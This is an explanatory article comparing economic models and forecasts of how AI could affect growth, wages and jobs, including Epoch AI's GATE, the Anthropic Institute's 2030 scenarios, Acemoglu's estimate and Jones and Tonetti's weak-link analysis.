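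Growth was also hard to slow down. On the default path, it could exceed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, but it passed 30% only when AI could do 50% to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho then added a third restriction, under which people who lose their work to AI never move to other tasks. With all three restrictions, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. Making it harder for one task to replace another usually didn't prevent a large acceleration either.

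This makes the result less sensitive to bottlenecks than many economists would expect, but none of these tests removes the assumption that software can eventually do every job. Replacing plumbers or nurses would also take robots, which GATE leaves out. Epoch AI gave the assumption about software as one reason the model's spending is unrealistic. Other omissions make the model's growth too slow. It leaves out improvements in technology outside AI and rapid self-improvement by software on a fixed stock of chips.

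The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and praised it for treating hardware and software separately, which was new to Golub. Golub mainly criticized the model for keeping the elasticity of substitution between tasks fixed, even though AI that handles routine work may make experienced staff more valuable now and later replace or supervise them. The model also has no new tasks for people to move into. Golub wanted a clearer explanation of why bigger AI systems should be cheaper to run on hard tasks, since companies usually charge more for using their largest models. Golub also suggested studying taxes and subsidies, because companies ignore both the wider benefits of their research and the risks it creates for others.

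Epoch AI warns in its guide to the model that the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, which makes the results unreliable for some settings. Users can check a strange result by changing the inputs slightly and seeing whether it persists.

Potlogea and Ho nevertheless became more confident that AI could greatly accelerate growth. They argued against extreme confidence in either direction, such as putting the chance of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99%. GATE supports this modest conclusion reasonably well. The 2027 figure deserves much less weight, because it depends on an investment boom that had not happened when the simulation was supposed to begin.

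### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes levels of AI capability and use in the United States by 2030, then calculates the consequences for growth, wages and jobs. It does not model computing power. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of the company that makes Claude, and so has a commercial interest in how people see AI's prospects. The paper lists its inputs, and readers can change the main ones on a public website.

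The paper assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme. Being in the middle does not make the substantial scenario a central forecast. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

Each scenario starts with the share of tasks that AI affects and how often people use AI for those tasks. In the substantial scenario these are 30% and 40%, so AI is involved in 12% of all work. All of that work is in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. AI is therefore involved in 19% of cognitive work (12% divided by 62%). AI does three quarters of that by itself and helps a person with the rest, so it automates about 14% of cognitive work.

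| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work involving AI | 0% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Cognitive work AI automates | 0% | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The effect on productivity is a short multiplication. In the substantial scenario, AI cuts the cost of each task it is used for by 0.45 in logarithms, which is the same as raising productivity on that task by 57%. Labour's share of income is 0.6, so TFP rises by about

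0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3%. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from capital. Automation makes machines more useful, people invest in more of them, and the capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would have been without AI.

Income moves towards the owners of capital because the wages for an automated task disappear even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third larger than it would be without AI, but total labour income is almost the same. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower, while wages elsewhere are 34% higher.

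The simulation follows the job market month by month. Companies lay off cognitive workers when wages don't fall fast enough to keep them employed, and those workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the extreme scenario, 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030. More capable AI is only part of the reason, because Korinek and colleagues also assumed in this scenario that AI creates no new tasks for people and that changing occupation is harder. A job search outside a worker's own group is 4% as effective as one inside it, compared with 17% in the modest scenario, a figure in line with past data.

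The paper's biggest simplification is to treat AI's progress as an input. Growth pays for more research, but better technology doesn't lead to more automation, so the model lacks the feedback loops that can produce a singularity. Even in the extreme scenario, the extra research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues consider a likely lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which introduces the scenarios to the public, says the extreme one would probably require AI that improves itself. The model includes such AI only through the large productivity gains it assumes. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030.

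According to Anthropic, some outside economists who read an early draft thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

All three scenarios start from mid-2026, when AI affected an estimated 14% of tasks and people used it in about 10% of cases. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of all work. That share would have to grow by about a third each year to reach the modest scenario's 4% by 2030. It would have to grow by about 85% a year in the substantial scenario and more than double every year in the extreme one. Within cognitive occupations, the affected share of tasks in mid-2026 was 22%. This isn't directly comparable to Davidson's 20% starting line, because it counts tasks for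 which people regularly use Claude, including many where it only helps, whereas Davidson counts only tasks where AI could replace everyone doing them.

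## Why many economists forecast smaller effects

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by how often people use it and how much it saves. Daron Acemoglu did nearly the same calculation with smaller numbers and got 0.07 percentage points a year, the lowest forecast in Cunningham's list.

### Acemoglu's calculation

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates cost savings in one part of an economy to productivity in the whole. If a task accounts for a share s of GDP and its cost falls by a fraction c, TFP rises by about s × c. The saving frees workers and equipment, whose market price measures what they can produce elsewhere.

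Acemoglu estimates that over ten years, firms will adopt AI for tasks that account for 4.6% of GDP, and that AI will cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4%. In a $30 trillion economy, firms spend $1.38 trillion on those tasks, so AI would free resources worth about $200 billion, or 0.66% of GDP.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs.

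| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's first two rows multiply to 4.6% and his next two to 14.4%. The biggest disagreement is about how many tasks AI could affect. Changing only that input from 20% to 60% raises Acemoglu's estimate to 2%. Aghion and Bunel's total is 0.68 points a year, slightly more than the 0.6-point rise in TFP growth during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

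Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because early studies of AI mostly measured tasks that are easy to learn. Harder tasks, such as many decisions that depend on context, have no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers the estimate by a fifth, to less than 0.53%. The estimate would fall by that much if, for example, AI saved only half as much on two fifths of the work.

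In June 2026, Acemoglu was still forecasting a productivity gain of roughly 0.55% over a decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). That corresponds to a 1% to 1.5% rise in GDP, because higher productivity also leads to more investment. He said that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and he doubted that AGI was near. His disagreement with people who expect explosive growth is therefore partly about what AI will be able to do.

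The formula measures what AI saves on existing work, so it leaves out products and services that nobody could provide before. Acemoglu discusses these separately and warns that some, such as algorithms for manipulating people online, could do harm. The formula also treats an automated scientist as a saved salary, although the scientist's discoveries could raise productivity throughout the economy. Its inputs come from evidence available in 2024, when AI was much less capable. The Anthropic Institute's modest scenario reaches about the same TFP gain by 2030, in six years instead of ten.

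### Weak links

An economist who expects far more capable AI than Acemoglu does can still forecast slow growth because of weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

To see how strong the effect can be, divide the economy into software, X₁, and everything else, X₂. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the production function from the clinic example becomes

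1/Y = a/X₁ + b/X₂

where a and b are constants. In a competitive market, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that input's share of spending. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so its term is 2% of the total. With unlimited software the term disappears, 1/Y falls by 2%, and output rises by 1/0.98, or about 2%.

For any σ below 1, making a share s of the economy unlimited multiplies output by

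(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti also applied this formula to cognitive work, which they assumed to be a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The calculation holds everything else fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining tasks, so the displaced cognitive workers in effect stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. Spread over 20 years, that one-time rise would still add only about 2 percentage points to annual growth.

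The evidence that σ is low is indirect. Economists have often estimated how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. A 2022 review of those studies argued for an average of 0.3, and two papers from 2021 and 2025 give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because the estimates include firms moving tasks from people to machines, while σ describes substitution between tasks. They also note that the share of income paid to the owners of computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. A σ below 1 implies such a decline, as with the clinic's paperwork. This is good evidence that cheap computing has not replaced other inputs so far, but it can't show how many human tasks future AI will take over.

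### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. TFP growth is therefore

baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

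In US private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%. The March 2026 version of the paper estimates that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second term is then about 1.3% a year, which accounts for all the growth. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower. Machines would have kept getting better at the same tasks, but those tasks would have mattered less and less.

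To make these estimates, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. No statistics existed, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. The answers imply that machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2%.

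The weakest part of the study is its reliance on ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to measure the uncertainty, but repetition won't reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

They then simulated a future in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. In one calibration, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. In the other calibration, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by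 2040, and the model reaches a singularity around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth in this simulation starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a simple ratio:

(h + x/(1−σ))/g

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the initial rate of automation and g is the initial growth rate of total output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5% for h, 3% for g and 0.3 for σ. With these values, the ratio is almost exactly 1 when x is 1.7% and about 2 when x is 4%. The boundary between steady and explosive growth is a ratio of 1, which x reaches at about 1.75%, so a small error in the ChatGPT estimates could put the historical economy on either side. But an explosion would still be far off, since it takes 40 years even at a ratio of 2.

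The paper's numbers have changed between versions. In the February 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti said that capital productivity had grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than other productivity. In the March version, they put the gap at 3 points across industries. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones's slides from May, shows faster growth than before in the computer-industry calibration, reaching 13% by 2040, but barely changes the slower calibration. The most recent version of the paper is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper dated 23 November 2026. Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June, according to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article.

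### How fast the bottlenecks could shrink

Bottlenecks did not prevent explosive growth in the model by Davidson and colleagues as long as automation advanced fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti's framework helps to explain why. Suppose machines can do unlimited amounts of every automated task, and L equally productive people share the remaining fraction r of tasks. The most the economy can produce is then proportional to

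L / r^(1/(1−σ))

If r stays fixed, output can't exceed this ceiling however good the machines become. But halving r raises the ceiling 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and fewer tasks limit output.

At the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, r halves in about 40 years and the ceiling rises by roughly 2.4% a year. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, the ceiling rises by about 6% a year. For it to rise by 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, or 12% if σ were 0.5. Explosive growth therefore depends more on the speed of automation than on the exact value of σ.

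The evidence on the speed of automation is mixed. Automation would have to be several times faster than in any industry Jones and Tonetti studied. On METR's software tasks, though, Tadepalli estimated that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining work every 131 days, far above the required rate. But those tasks test what AI can do on a computer, so we can infer little from them about how quickly hospitals or building firms will hand over their work.

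Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to different expectations about robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia. Bayesian Investor expects robots with general human ability by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. If such robots arrived and firms could build enough of them, human labour would no longer be the bottleneck and a low σ would matter much less. Energy or materials could then become the bottleneck.

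Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model itself for three choices that slow the simulated acceleration. In the model, research improves machines at all tasks together, whereas companies have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI, and its parameters come from decades when AI was much weaker. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

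### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Some economists accept that AI will become extremely capable but doubt that GDP will follow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that an ordinary textbook model can produce a growth explosion. They then argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would require all of the following:

1. Automation happens quickly and across the whole economy.
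2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting their money to things that machines can't fully supply, such as personal attention or scarce land.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The second assumption rules out Baumol's cost disease.

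Weak links make the fourth more important than it may seem. Jones warns that weak links may bring AI's harms sooner even as they delay its benefits. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from Jones and Tonetti. A tenfold productivity gain on tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, but a tenfold loss on the same tasks cuts output by 68% at first. The 68% figure matches σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, the same loss would cut output by only 8%, so the size of this danger is very uncertain.

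The fifth assumption is not strictly necessary, because machines that build more machines were enough in one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models. But that model depends even more heavily on the first three assumptions.

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% in this period "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. They point out that 4.7% a year would already double income in 15 years, while 16.6% would multiply it by ten. They have also bet that growth in US real GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a weak test of their baseline because they would win even if growth reached 14%. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, total GDP grows 15.4% in 2030, which would put growth per person close to the bet's 15% limit.

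### What experts expect and what the data show

Few of the experts in the 2026 forecasting survey expected growth anywhere near double digits. Karger and colleagues report that their median forecast was 2.5% a year, or about 4% if AI progress was rapid. The economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario was 3.5%. They gave that scenario a 14% chance, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 under it was 1% to 7%.

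In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms all software engineers and manages companies as well as highly competent chief executives, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks. In the growth models, replacing that much human work can raise growth far above 4%. According to Karger and colleagues, economists expected less for several reasons, including slow adoption, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. Some said that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Davidson's objection to such arguments is that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. The other reasons are about how quickly an economy can use what AI makes possible. The survey closed in February 2026, so its forecasts don't reflect AI progress since then.

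US productivity has been growing fairly quickly, but quarterly figures vary too much to settle the argument. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, though manufacturing productivity grew at only 0.3%. An effect as small as Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year would be undetectable in these figures, and even Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 would be hard to separate from the effects of other causes.

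*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appeared to be small so far. The recent pickup in growth probably came from changes that began before generative AI spread, and most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. These findings rested mostly on evidence available by June. The economists still thought large and lasting productivity effects were likely as more data centres open and firms learn to use AI well.
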